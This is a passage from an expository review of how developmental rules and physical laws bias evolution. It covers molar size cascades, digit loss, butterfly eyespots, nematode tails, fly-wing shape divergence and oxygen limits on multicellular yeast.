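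The largest group of exceptions to the rule is extinct. Of 22 early hoofed mammals and their presumed relatives, 18 had a second molar larger than both its neighbours. These animals probably don't form a single branch of the family tree, so they may have evolved this arrangement separately because they ate similar food.

Upper molars fit the rule somewhat less well than lower ones. Billet and Bardin (2021), in *Segmental Series and Size*, measured upper molars in nearly 300 species of placental mammals and found that the second molar was usually larger than the rule allows. They also found that species with larger teeth tend to have relatively larger rear molars, an influence the formula leaves out. Rhinoceroses, cats and bears are exceptions, with large teeth at the front of the molar row and small ones (or none) at the back. *You Should Look a Gift Ungulate in the Mouth* (2026) lists many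 primates, rodents, carnivorans and hoofed mammals among the animals that depart from the model, and treats the cascade as one part of a larger patterning system.

If the cascade determines which variants arise, differences between individuals of the same species should follow its line too. Vitek, Roseman and Bloch (2020), in *Mammal Molar Size Ratios and the Inhibitory Cascade at the Intraspecific Scale*, measured 70 cotton mice, chosen partly because the species resembles the house mouse. The variation did not follow the model, nor had it in earlier studies of primates. So the rule describes tooth buds in a dish and differences between some species, but not these differences between individuals. Perhaps individual teeth vary for many small reasons that cancel out in species averages.

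### A corridor with selection at its edges

Primates show why a match between a growth rule and a group's evolutionary history is hard to interpret. In *Rules of teeth development align microevolution with macroevolution in extant and extinct primates*, Machado, Mongle and colleagues (2023) compiled molar measurements from 480 species, roughly half of them extinct, and compared statistical models of how the teeth had evolved over about 75 million years. When they described each species by the lengths or areas of its teeth, the best model needed different rates of evolution for different branches of the tree. When they used the two ratios that matter in the cascade, a single process fitted all primates.

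In that model, species evolve along a corridor that follows the cascade's line. Changes along the corridor barely reduce fitness, so they happen at about the pace genetic drift would produce. But drift alone would have scattered the species much more widely. Machado and colleagues conclude that selection has kept removing primates whose molars strayed from the line.

That leaves two explanations for the empty space on either side of the line. Rows of molars off the line may work badly for chewing, and selection may have shaped tooth growth to avoid them. The growth rule would then be largely a product of past selection. Or the growth process may have come first, and animals that depart from it may do poorly because something else in their development has gone wrong. In that case, the growth rule would steer evolution. Machado and colleagues find it hard to determine how the match arose.

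The rule itself can evolve. *Genetic mapping of molar size relations identifies inhibitory locus for third molars* reports three regions of the mouse genome that alter how strongly the front molars control the third. The regions overlap with genes for known signalling molecules. A lineage can therefore change both the strength of the cascade along the tooth row and the balance of activation and inhibition. Halliday and Goswami suggest that small changes of this kind could explain the different slopes in mice, voles and dogs.

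Larger changes have come from the timing of growth. Hlusko (2025), in *Taking evo-devo to the next level*, describes a vole study by Lafuma and others. Voles' first molars have far more cusps (raised points) than those of mice. The vole lineage started with five cusps and added more in pairs, repeatedly reaching nine and in some cases eleven. In the 24 hours after the first cusp begins to appear, a vole's molar grows much faster than a mouse's, which leaves room for extra cusps. The mouse's molar later grows faster than the vole's, but by then the pattern has less opportunity to change. Hlusko adds that the variety of teeth in one large group of bats seems to come from two cascades running in opposite directions, one for the molars and one for the premolars in front of them, combined with changes in how fast the jaw grows.

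The vole study also gives a reason for caution about the original mouse experiment. Vole molars grown outside the jaw were wider and had fewer cusps than normal. The surrounding bone affects a tooth's shape, and teeth grown in a culture dish lack that influence.

### How a limb bud divides into digits

The molar cascade adjusts the sizes of teeth that form in sequence. Activation and inhibition can also divide uniform tissue into separate parts. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out the basic idea in 1952, and Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt later developed the version biologists usually apply to embryos.

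In a simple model of digit formation, each cell in a row of identical cells in a limb bud makes a little of an activator, a substance that stimulates its own production and that of an inhibitor. The inhibitor suppresses the activator and spreads faster. If one spot happens to have slightly more activator than its surroundings, the excess stimulates further production and grows into a peak. Inhibitor from that peak spreads outwards and prevents other peaks from forming nearby, but it thins out with distance, so a second peak can grow beyond its reach, then a third. The cells at each peak go on to form the cartilage of a digit, and those in between do not. No cell needs separate instructions about its place in the pattern. *How Do the Correct Number of Cusps Form in a Tooth?* (Oxford University Press) makes the same point about similar models of teeth.

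The distance between peaks depends on how strongly the substances react and how fast they spread. If the peaks are 0.2 millimetres apart, a bud one millimetre wide has room for about five. A bud 0.8 millimetres wide has room for four. A gradual reduction in the size of the bud therefore removes whole digits, and the limb does not pass through a stage with four and a half. (The reactions can change as well, so a narrower bud need not always have fewer digits.)

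In 1985, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale tested the connection between cell number and digits by treating the limb buds of frog and salamander embryos with colchicine, a drug that blocks cell division. Frogs mostly lost the first toe and salamanders mostly the fifth and fourth, as they have in evolution. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller note that the losses of individual toe bones also largely matched those in evolution, though less neatly.

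Frogs and salamanders form their toes in different orders, and in both groups the toes that form last are the first to be lost. Any process that makes toes in a fixed order and runs short of cells before the end can explain this, not only Turing's mechanism. Similarly, according to *The evolution of anthropoid molar proportions*, the last teeth to develop within a given part of the dentition are almost always the first that a lineage loses.

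Frietson Galis and colleagues disputed this account of toe loss. They argued that evolution usually removes a digit by destroying a rudiment that has already formed, and that most vertebrates keep five digits because the genes involved have too many other functions. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller replied that Galis's argument addresses a different question. It may explain why digits are hard to lose, but Alberch and Gale wanted to know why frogs and salamanders lose different ones. Even if a rudiment forms and then stops growing, a shortage of dividing cells could be the cause, and the last digits to form would still be the most likely to be lost.

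The reply is convincing on that narrower question. An explanation based on selection alone would have to suppose that losing the first toe suited frogs, that losing the last suited salamanders, and that a drug removed those same toes by coincidence. Selection could still have determined whether a lineage lost toes at all, for instance by favouring smaller bodies and so reducing the number of cells in each limb bud. Many different mutations could have the same effect on cell number, so the rule predicts which toe will disappear but not which gene will change.

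Changes in growth can also add digits. Mutations that keep cells dividing where the last digits form give cats extra toes, usually on the inner side of the paw. In computer models based on activation and inhibition, the number of cells and the reaction rates both affect whether an extra digit appears.

### Eyespots that could and could not be separated

Studies of toe loss compare groups that separated long ago, but with butterflies, researchers could apply the selection themselves. *Bicyclus anynana*, a brown African butterfly, has a row of eyespots along the edges of its wings, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Cells at the centre release a signal that weakens with distance. The surrounding cells make black pigment where the signal is strong, and gold where it is weaker but still above a lower threshold.

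The size of an eyespot depends mainly on the strength of the signal from its centre, and its proportions of black and gold depend on the thresholds at which the surrounding cells respond to that signal. The difference matters because each eyespot has its own centre, whereas the thresholds seem to be shared across all or much of the wing surface.

Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, selected on the size of two eyespots. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, compared that experiment with a similar one on colour. In some lines, the researchers selected for the same change in both spots, such as two large spots or two mostly black ones. In others, they selected for opposite changes, such as one large spot and one small, or one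 black and one gold. They selected two replicate lines in each direction for ten generations.

Spot size and spot colour responded very differently to selection, although the two traits had looked similar in the starting populations. Butterflies with one large spot tended to have another large one, with a correlation of 0.52, and the correlation for colour was 0.42. The estimated genetic correlations were also similar, at 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. For both traits, some individuals had mismatched spots. The table gives the change in each spot per unit of selection applied, as a range across all the lines.

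| Character | Selection for the same change in both spots | Selection for opposite changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29–0.37 | 0.20–0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10–0.19 | 0.00–0.04 |

Selection for opposite changes in size worked about as well as selection for the same change, and it quickly produced combinations of large and small spots that no butterfly in the starting population had. Selection for opposite changes in colour produced no new combinations. In some lines, a spot showed no significant response.

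Allen and colleagues tested the proposed cause by damaging the wings of young pupae between two eyespots, which makes an extra eyespot grow there. The extra spot was blacker in lines selected for black spots and more golden in lines selected for gold, although nobody had selected on that part of the wing. Selection had altered the thresholds well beyond the two target spots. This also suggests why breeders could not make use of mismatched colours in the starting population. The mismatches may have been accidents of growth in single wing compartments, and so not heritable.

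This comparison comes close to testing the steering claim, because the breeders set the direction of selection and applied it to two characters that varied in similar ways. It is imperfect because the colour experiment used spots on the underside of the hindwing and the size experiment used spots on the upper side of the forewing, so they differed in more than their growth mechanism. Ten generations without a response also don't show that separate colours are impossible, since a rare mutation might still separate the thresholds.

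Related species suggest that the limit has mattered for longer than ten generations. Allen and colleagues show several *Bicyclus* species in which the spots on one wing differ greatly in size but match in their balance of black and gold. That balance varies between species. Predators and mates may instead have produced this pattern by preferring matching colours. The laboratory result makes that explanation less necessary but doesn't exclude it.

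### Repeated changes in the tails of worms

Kiontke, Kolysh and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental constraints in the repeated evolution of male tail characters in rhabditid and diplogastrid nematodes*, looked for growth rules in changes that had evolved more than once. If separate lineages reach the same form through the same developmental step, they may have had few other routes. Different steps would show that development was less restrictive.

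Males of these small roundworms have up to nine pairs of touch-sensitive organs, called papillae, around the rear opening, and a pair of chemical sensors called phasmids. In some species the phasmids are behind all the papillae, and in many others they are in front of the last three pairs. The researchers counted eight changes in the shape of the tail tip, four in the number of papillae and four in the position of the phasmids (or three, on another version of the family tree).

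On each side of the body, a single cell produces the phasmid's socket and the last three papillae. In the laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, this cell divides into a front daughter that makes the papillae and a rear daughter that makes the socket. The phasmid could have moved forward during evolution because the two daughters swapped roles, and mutations in one signalling gene cause this swap in *C. elegans*. Alternatively, the daughters could have kept their roles while their descendants changed places.

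Kiontke and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by killing single cells with a laser in young worms and checking what was missing in the adults. In *Pelodera strongyloides*, which has forward phasmids, killing the front daughter removed the three papillae in all seven males tested, and killing the rear daughter removed the phasmid in all six. Two other species with forward phasmids gave matching results. The daughters had kept their roles, so the cells must have moved. In some species they move before the papillae begin to form, and in others much later.

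The cells that make the papillae also pass through an early arrangement that is nearly the same in every species the team examined, though the species reach it at different times. Most differences among adult tails arise later, as cells migrate.

The *C. elegans* mutants can grow with the daughters' roles reversed, which complicates the claim that development imposed this limit. Kiontke and colleagues suggest that natural populations don't evolve this way because of pleiotropy, meaning that the signalling pathway has other functions in the embryo. If so, the missing variants do arise and selection removes them, whereas in the butterfly case there was almost no heritable variation for selection to act on.

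Both development and selection seem to limit the number of papillae. Worms with extra papillae occasionally appear, including one male with two extra on one side, yet almost no species in these groups has more than nine pairs. Development can produce these variants, but selection apparently eliminates them. Losses look more like the result of a developmental bias. Two lineages lost a papilla from the same group of three, possibly the same one. In *C. elegans*, weak mutations in a gene needed for all the papillae affect that papilla most.

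### Which of the three claims the cases support

The frogs, salamanders and butterflies support the steering claim best, because in each case an experiment on living animals predicted a pattern among species. The evidence from molars is weaker, because the rule fits many groups only loosely and selection may have produced some of the fit. But these examples mostly show steering of variation in existing parts, not of novelties. The extra cusps of voles and the extra toes of Maine Coon cats are borderline cases.

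All four organs kept changing while their growth rules applied, as the compatibility claim requires, at least for changes this modest. Lineages sometimes changed further by altering how an organ grows than by staying within its old limits, as the voles did.

None of the cases supports the enabling claim, and the butterflies count somewhat against it. Selection produced new combinations of eyespot size, which is controlled separately in each spot, but not of eyespot colour, which is under shared control. Size also changed more than colour when selection favoured matching spots, by four to six standard deviations in ten generations compared with two to three. This weakens the argument that shared control has a compensating advantage because a single mutation can recolour every spot at once and keep the pattern coherent.

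## Fly wings and the long-term effect of developmental bias

The growth rules for molars, toes and eyespots each predict a few particular forms. For fly wings, biologists have instead measured how shape varies in many directions at once, and found that the pattern closely matches how wings have evolved over periods of up to 185 million years. But wings have evolved too slowly for a shortage of variation to explain the match, and biologists disagree about what does.

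### How genetic variation deflects selection

When selection acts on several traits, the genetic links between them affect the outcome. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande expressed this in an equation:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, measures how steeply fitness rises or falls as each trait increases. The genetic covariance matrix, G, gives the heritable variance of each trait and how much the traits vary together.

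Suppose wing length and wing width in a population of flies each have a genetic variance of 4. Their covariance is 3, because most mutations that lengthen the wing also widen it. Selection favours longer and slightly narrower wings, with a gradient of 1 for length and −0.5 for width.

Change in length = (4 × 1) + (3 × −0.5) = 2.5

Change in width = (3 × 1) + (4 × −0.5) = 1

The wings get wider, although selection favours narrower ones. On a graph of wing width against length, selection points 27 degrees below the length axis, but the population moves 22 degrees above it, closer to the 45-degree line along which the wings vary most. In 1996 the biologist Dolph Schluter named this direction of greatest genetic variation the "genetic line of least resistance".

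The deflection should be temporary. If there is one best wing shape, the wings widen at first, but as their length approaches the best value, selection acts mainly on width and they narrow. They eventually reach the best shape if there is some genetic variation in every direction. G can also change from one generation to the next. Schluter therefore expected lines of least resistance to matter only early in the divergence of species. But Stansfield and Parsons (2024) point out in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* that the stickleback fish he studied had followed their line of least resistance for at least four million years.

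### Forty million years of fruit-fly wings

In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) looked for a longer-lasting match in the Drosophilidae, the family that includes the laboratory fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They located 12 vein junctions on each of more than 50,000 wings. They used the positions of these junctions to calculate each wing's size and 20 independent measures of its shape, each describing one way the junctions can shift relative to one another.

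The team estimated how much variation in wing shape new mutations add per generation in *D. melanogaster*, how much heritable variation a Florida population contained, and how fast wings had diverged among more than 100 species. The kinds of shape change that mutation produced most readily also varied most within the population and had diverged most between species. The amount of variation added by mutation accounted for 92% of the differences in divergence rate between kinds of shape change, and the divergence rate rose almost in proportion to it.

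That near-proportionality may come from the method. Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, noted that Houle's team had chosen its directions by averaging the mutation data and the species data, which favours directions that the two share. When they tried the method on simulated wings, the results indicated proportionality whatever the true relationship, with a correlation above 0.6 even where none existed. When they took the directions from the mutation data alone, the relationship was weaker but still present, with a tenfold increase in mutational variance accompanying about a 3.5-fold increase in divergence rate.

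### What left and right wings reveal

Measurements of mutation reflect both how development responds to mutations and how often different parts of the genome mutate. Rohner and Berger (2023) isolated the role of development in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* by comparing the left and right wings of the same fly. Both wings have the same genes and grew in the same environment, so random differences between them come from small accidents of development. If such accidents often shift one vein junction but rarely another, development controls the position of the first junction less tightly.

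Rohner and Berger measured the wings of 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a black scavenger fly. They measured every wing twice to separate real asymmetry from measurement error, and they removed any consistent difference between left and right. The remaining asymmetry made up about 8% of all the variation in wing shape, and it was larger in some directions of shape change than in others. This pattern accounted for 77% of the variation in how much 36 related species and subspecies had diverged in each direction. It also accounted for 76% of the variation across directions in the mutational variance of *D. melanogaster*, although that species belongs to a different family, the Drosophilidae, which separated from the family of *S. punctum* about 64 million years ago. It accounted for only 38% of the variation in divergence among the Drosophilidae.

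The most variable junctions are those of the crossveins, the short veins that connect the long ones. The long veins form separately on the upper and lower surfaces of the future wing and have to line up when the surfaces meet, which probably requires tight control. Crossveins form later, once the surfaces are in contact. Rohner and Berger suggest that this difference in timing explains why crossvein positions vary more.

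Development predicted recent adaptation less well. Populations of *S. punctum* at different latitudes differ mainly in how wide their wings are for their length, probably because of climate. Only 14% of the developmental variation lay in the direction of these differences, compared with 5% for a random direction. Wings can evidently adapt in directions that development does not strongly favour.

### Nine hundred species and too little change

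Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to a much larger group of flies, about 185 million years old, that includes houseflies and tsetse flies. They took wing shapes from photographs and scientific drawings of 933 species and analysed divergence among 43 families. For 19 species with both a photograph and a drawing, the two sources agreed almost perfectly.

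Divergence among the families correlated with mutational variance in *D. melanogaster* (0.89) and with developmental variance in *S. punctum* (0.87). Rohner and Berger took the directions they compared from a separate set of measurements, which guards against the problem that Jiang and Zhang identified. But each correlation rests on just ten directions of shape change, regardless of how many species contributed data.

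The amount of divergence is harder to explain. Under genetic drift alone, the variance among species should grow each generation by twice the variance that mutation adds. Houle and colleagues found that a million years of evolution had produced only as much variance among species as 187 generations of mutation would add. At one generation a year, drift would have produced as much as two million generations of mutation, more than 10,000 times the observed amount. At ten generations a year, which is more realistic for fruit flies, the gap is more than 100,000-fold. Rohner and Berger also found a gap of about 10,000-fold for the larger group, assuming one generation a year.

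Selection could have changed wings quickly too. In the laboratory, it can shift the shape of fruit-fly wings by several genetic standard deviations within tens of generations, whereas the average change over a million years in nature was 0.7. If a lack of variation had slowed wing evolution, lineages should have evolved fastest in the most variable directions, but Rohner and Berger found no such tendency along the branches of the family tree. Any explanation must therefore account for both why wings changed so little and why they changed in the direction they did.

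### Mutations with harmful side effects

Much of the variation may be useless to evolution because mutations that alter the wing also harm something else. Houle and colleagues thought this implausible because it would require the harmful share of mutations to happen to be similar for every kind of shape change.

Jiang and Zhang showed by simulation that no such coincidence is necessary. In their model, wing shape itself has no effect on fitness, but mutations that alter it also disturb other traits, so selection removes most of these mutations. The most variable wing traits depend on the most genes, so mutations affecting them have the most side effects, and selection removes the largest share of them. Divergence still increases with mutational variance, but less than proportionally, as in their reanalysis. The surviving mutations accumulate slowly by drift, so related species remain similar.

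Real wing mutations might not have these side effects. To find out, Rohner and Berger reared 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum* and recorded lifespan, speed of development, juvenile survival, body size and early reproduction. Some lines did better than others on several of these measures, but this was unrelated to wing shape. Rohner and Berger acknowledge that the experiment could have missed subtle effects.

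Some side effects occur within the wing. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* defines conditional evolvability as the expected response of a trait to selection when the traits linked to it must stay constant. In the example of wing length and width, holding width constant reduces the usable variance in length from 4 to 1.75. Houle and colleagues made the same calculation for all their wing measurements, and the usable variance fell about tenfold, a reduction far too small to close the gap.

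*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) argues that selection on wing size alone may be enough to explain these alignments. Selection that strongly restricts wing size also removes many mutations that change both size and shape. *D. melanogaster* has unusually little standing variation in wing size for the amount that mutation supplies, as expected if selection keeps removing it. In Cai's simulations, strong selection on size slowed the divergence of shape about a hundredfold and preserved its match with mutation. At least another hundredfold of slowing remains to be explained, though Cai notes that even stronger selection would slow divergence further.

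### Selection may have shaped development

Rohner and Berger prefer a different explanation, in which past selection produced the developmental bias. Larger wings may need a somewhat different shape to work well. If selection favoured the same combinations of size and shape for long enough, development might evolve to produce those combinations more readily. Development and divergence would then match because selection had shaped both.

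Among 127 species of known wing size, Rohner and Berger found that wing shape changes with size in a direction in which development produces much variation and species have diverged widely. This fits their explanation, but when they removed the effect of size, the correlations between divergence and the two measures of bias fell only to 0.82 and 0.79. Selection for the right shape at each size therefore explains little of the match, and they have not identified other combinations that selection favours. Theorists also disagree about how easily selection can reshape the effects of mutations. In some models it can do so fairly quickly, but in others it can do so only under restrictive conditions.

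### Measuring selection on wing shape

Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, measured selection on wing shape directly. They placed a red-eyed *D. melanogaster*, the test fly, in a vial with a brown-eyed rival of the same sex and a brown-eyed mate. They removed the adults after two days and counted the offspring by eye colour once they had matured. The red-eyed offspring were the test fly's. They scored 91,632 offspring and had complete records of fitness and wing shape for 1,806 test flies.

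Flies whose wings were far from the average shape left fewer offspring, a pattern biologists call stabilising selection. It was about ten times stronger in males than in females. Brändén and De Lisle say this difference explains why Rohner and Berger, who measured adult reproduction only in females, found no sign of it.

They think that selection probably acted on side effects, not on the wings themselves. Flies in small vials have little need to fly well, and this population had been adapting to laboratory life for more than 500 generations. Selection was also strongest against the most variable kinds of shape change, as expected under Jiang and Zhang's explanation. In addition, 29 flies without normal crossveins reproduced about as well as the rest, although that is too few flies to rule out a considerable disadvantage. Courtship may complicate this interpretation, because males sing with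 their wings and selection was mostly on males.

Brändén and De Lisle still found the selection against unusual shapes after accounting for wing size, so selection on size cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this population.

### Drift around an optimum

To see whether selection of this strength could hold wings in place for millions of years, Brändén and De Lisle used the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. Drift moves the average shape of each lineage at random, while selection pulls it back towards an optimum, more strongly the farther it has strayed. Eventually the two balance, and the variance among lineages settles at

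V = G / (2αN)

G is now a single number, the total genetic variance in wing shape. The strength of the pull is α, and N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate as the real one. Brändén and De Lisle estimated α at 0.00017 from their experiment and took G from the data of Houle's team. Their results imply a G of about 261, which gives these predictions:

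| Effective population size | Predicted variance among species |
|---|---|
| 140 | about 5,480 |
| 5,000 | about 154 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.8 |

The observed variance is 5,487, so the model fits if N is about 140. Without stabilising selection, N would have to be nearly 20 million.

Some estimates of *Drosophila* population size are close to 200, but others for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. Brändén and De Lisle also concede that a single best wing shape for all these flies is unlikely. In their model, a lineage loses half of any departure from the optimum in about 4,000 generations, or 400 years at ten generations a year. At that rate, species would soon lose all trace of their ancestors' wing shapes, yet Houle and colleagues found that ancestry predicts 90% of the similarity between species. Optima that move or differ between lineages could solve these problems, but no theory specifies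 where the optima should be.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with Lande's equation, in which the response to selection depends on genetic variance. The pull in each direction should then be α multiplied by the genetic variance in that direction. The genetic variance cancels out of the formula, leaving 1/(2αN). If N is 140, the variance is 21 in each direction, or 420 across all 20, which is less than a tenth of the observed figure. Matching that figure would require an N of about 11. On this calculation, the measured selection is more than strong enough to explain why wings have changed so little, but a single fixed optimum fits the differences between species even worse.

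Stabilising selection does not explain the direction of change either. It was strongest against the most variable kinds of shape change, so on its own it should have made them less variable. Brändén and De Lisle therefore think that development mainly determines which kinds of shape vary most. Most of the evidence would make sense if selection limits how far wings change and development influences the direction, though neither explains why related species resemble each other so strongly.

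### The same pattern in other traits

Variation also predicts evolution in traits other than wings. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a match between mutation and 100 million years of divergence in nematode embryo size. Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2024) call the general puzzle the "paradox of predictability" in *The paradox of predictability provides a bridge between micro- and macroevolution*.

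In the broadest survey, *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection* (2024), Holstad, Voje and colleagues compiled data on hundreds of traits from living species and 589 fossil series from 150 lineages. They measured evolvability as genetic variance scaled to the average size of the trait, and estimated it for fossils from the variation among specimens. A trait with twice the evolvability had typically diverged about 38% more between populations and 28% more between species. Evolvability explained 30% of the variation in divergence between populations, but only 12% between species.

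Again, the traits had enough variation to evolve much faster than they did. With moderate evolvability and moderate selection, the typical difference between fossil samples would take only 29 generations to evolve, while the median gap between consecutive samples was 35,115 years. Holstad and colleagues also doubt that selection had shaped the variation to match how the traits evolved, because stabilising selection would have to be at least 10,000 times stronger on some traits than on others.

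They propose that the optimum for each trait fluctuates rapidly within limits, and that populations lag behind it. The variance of the trait's average over time is then

D = Vr / (r + a)

where V is the variance of the optimum, a is how quickly the optimum fluctuates, and r is how quickly the population follows it. By Lande's equation, r increases with genetic variance. If V is 100, a is 0.09 and r is 0.01, then D is 10. Doubling the genetic variance doubles r and raises D to about 18. If r were already ten times a, doubling it would make almost no difference, because the population would be tracking the optimum closely anyway. A shortage of variation can thus limit how far a trait moves even when there is plenty for slow, steady change.

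Rohner and Berger doubt that this explains fly wings. The fluctuations keep every lineage within the same limits, but the wings of different fly families have diverged over tens of millions of years. Holstad and colleagues' mechanism may work for about a million years before others replace it.

### Changes of shape without new parts

In all this time, the wing layout of the flies in these studies hardly changed. All but one of the species that Houle and colleagues measured have five long veins and two crossveins. The exception, the Hawaiian fly *Drosophila silvestris*, has one extra crossvein, which may count as a novelty under the broad definition that includes the extra toes of Maine Coon cats.

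The method could not have recorded much novelty anyway, because it compares the positions of the same vein junctions on every wing. Rohner and Berger had to leave out species with reduced veins because they could not match the junctions, and they would have had to leave out a wing with an entirely new set of veins for the same reason.

Fly wings therefore support the steering claim only for changes in the shape of an existing part, and even there past selection may have produced some of the bias. They don't support the enabling claim, because nobody has compared these flies with similar flies that lack the bias, and lineages that changed in the favoured directions did not evolve faster than the rest. Houle and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on traits with a history of innovation, which could show whether the variation that mutation readily supplies also predicts which new parts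 appear.

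## Physical laws as limits and as sources of form

A lineage of flies can change how its wings develop, but it cannot change geometry or how fast oxygen diffuses through water. Such laws are universal constraints in the 1985 paper's sense, but their effects vary with an organism's size, materials and surroundings. Experimenters can alter those conditions, so some claims about physical limits are easier to test than claims about development.

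### Surface, volume and distance

An animal takes in oxygen through its surfaces and uses it throughout its volume. A cube-shaped animal 1 mm across has a surface of 6 mm² and a volume of 1 mm³. If it doubles in length and keeps its shape, it has a surface of 24 mm² and a volume of 8 mm³, so each cubic millimetre has half as much surface to supply it. To restore the old ratio, the larger animal needs a surface of 48 mm². It could get this by flattening into a sheet a third of a millimetre thick, with 24 mm² on each face, or by folding extra surface into its body.

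Distance is a separate problem. Molecules diffuse by random motion, and the typical time t to travel a distance x in one direction is

t = x² / 2D

where D is the diffusion coefficient. Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021), in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, use a value for oxygen in yeast clusters equal to 1,250 square micrometres per second, which gives these times:

| Distance | Typical time |
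|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 0.04 seconds |
| 0.1 mm | 4 seconds |
| 1 mm | 7 minutes |
| 1 cm | 11 hours |
| 1 m | 13 years |

Cells also use up oxygen before it can travel far. Bozdag and colleagues calculate the depth it reaches in a ball of cells as √(6DS/φ), where D is oxygen's diffusion coefficient, S is the oxygen concentration outside the ball, and φ is the rate at which the cells consume oxygen. With their values for yeast, the depth is about 0.037 mm at today's oxygen level and would only double if that level quadrupled.

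Thicker bodies therefore need a way to bring supplies closer to their cells. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, list hearts and blood vessels, which move fluid through the body, and guts and gills, which pack exchange surface into a small space. The first large many-celled organisms to spread across the oceans, by about 635 million years ago, had only thin layers of tissue, and circulatory systems came later.

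A heart moves substances over distances too long for diffusion, a problem that small animals don't have. Nobody can test whether the laws of diffusion produced the heart by comparing animals that have one with animals for which diffusion is fast over long distances. Researchers can remove a physical law only in simulations, for example by comparing artificial worlds with and without conservation of matter. In experiments on living organisms, they can change how severely a law limits the organisms.

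### Oxygen and the size of yeast clusters

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. When experimenters delete the gene *ACE2*, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form branching clusters known as snowflake yeast. A cluster grows until its crowded cells push hard enough to snap a connection, and the broken piece becomes a new cluster.

Bozdag and colleagues selected for larger clusters in 20 yeast populations, five in each of four treatments. Every day for 145 days, they let the yeast grow, left a sample to settle in a tube for four minutes, and kept only the bottom of the sample. Large clusters sink faster, so they were more likely to survive.

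| Yeast | Oxygen, as a share of today's level | Increase in average size |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to use oxygen | None usable | 93% |
| Dependent on oxygen | 24% | 9%, not statistically significant |
| Dependent on oxygen | 72% | 97% |
| Able to use oxygen or ferment | 25% | 37% |

Oxygen speeds up growth, but at the intermediate level it reaches only the outer cells. Small clusters have a larger share of their cells near the surface, so they grow faster, which offsets their slower sinking. Being large does not slow growth in this way for yeast that cannot use oxygen. The two groups that depended on oxygen give the clearest comparison, because they also had the same food.

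The team then made larger clusters by deleting two more genes and competed them with small ones. The large clusters won at high oxygen and without usable oxygen, but lost at the intermediate level. Mutations for large size were therefore possible, but selection removed them where oxygen was present but limited.

In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues extended the selection to 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, without the high-oxygen treatment. All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The clusters' average radius rose from 0.016 to 0.434 mm, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to 450,000. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic.

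The large clusters also had to stop breaking apart. Their cells became longer, which at first reduced crowding. Later the branches wound around one another, so a cluster held together even after some of its connections snapped. Clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood. The tangled branches are arguably a novelty, since the ancestral clusters had nothing like them.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with yeast that forms clumps when separate cells stick together. The clumping yeast apparently reached visible size easily by becoming stickier. Snowflake yeast needed longer cells, stronger connections and tangled branches, which took 400 to 600 daily rounds to evolve. This somewhat supports the claim that constraints enable novelty, because snowflake yeast broke more easily and evolved more new structure. But the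 two kinds differ in other ways, and the comparison was too short to show what clumping yeast might eventually evolve. The oxygen limit does not support the claim, since all ten populations that faced it stayed microscopic.

### Benefits that did not have to evolve

Geometry and physics also gave the yeast some useful properties that did not evolve as adaptations. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, each piece that breaks off a cluster has grown from a single cell. This usually makes the cells in a cluster genetically identical, so there is little conflict between them and selection can act on the cluster as a whole.

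*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, in yeast clusters that had evolved for 1,000 days. Diffusion should feed a cluster only up to about 0.05 mm across, yet clusters a millimetre across kept growing exponentially in still liquid. Yeast turns sugar into ethanol and carbon dioxide, which makes the nearby liquid lighter. This liquid rises from the top of the cluster and draws in fresh, sugary liquid from the sides.

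When the team turned the chamber upside down, the flow reversed relative to the chamber, as expected if gravity drives it. Dead clusters, live clusters without sugar, and small fragments of a large cluster produced no flow, but small clusters gathered into a large group did. The yeast had evolved in rapidly shaken test tubes, where it did not need this flow, so the flow was a by-product of large size and an open, tangled structure. A physical effect had removed a limit on growth that biologists expected only a transport organ to overcome.

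### Snowball Earth

Ice covered most of the Earth during two long glaciations between about 720 and 635 million years ago, a period known as Snowball Earth. Large multicellular organisms became widespread soon afterwards. *Physical constraints during Snowball Earth drive the evolution of multicellularity* (Crockett, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine whether cold, dark seas could have favoured these organisms.

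One study compared a drifting cell with a hollow, swimming ball of cells. Food reaches the drifting cell by diffusion, so its intake is proportional to its radius. If its needs are proportional to its volume, it can feed itself only up to a maximum size, and cutting the food supply to a quarter halves its maximum radius.

The swimming ball sweeps up food as it moves, and larger balls swim faster. If speed is proportional to radius, food intake rises with the cube of the radius, while the ball's needs rise only with the square because its cells form a single layer around an empty centre. The ball therefore has a minimum size, and cutting the food supply to a quarter quadruples the minimum radius.

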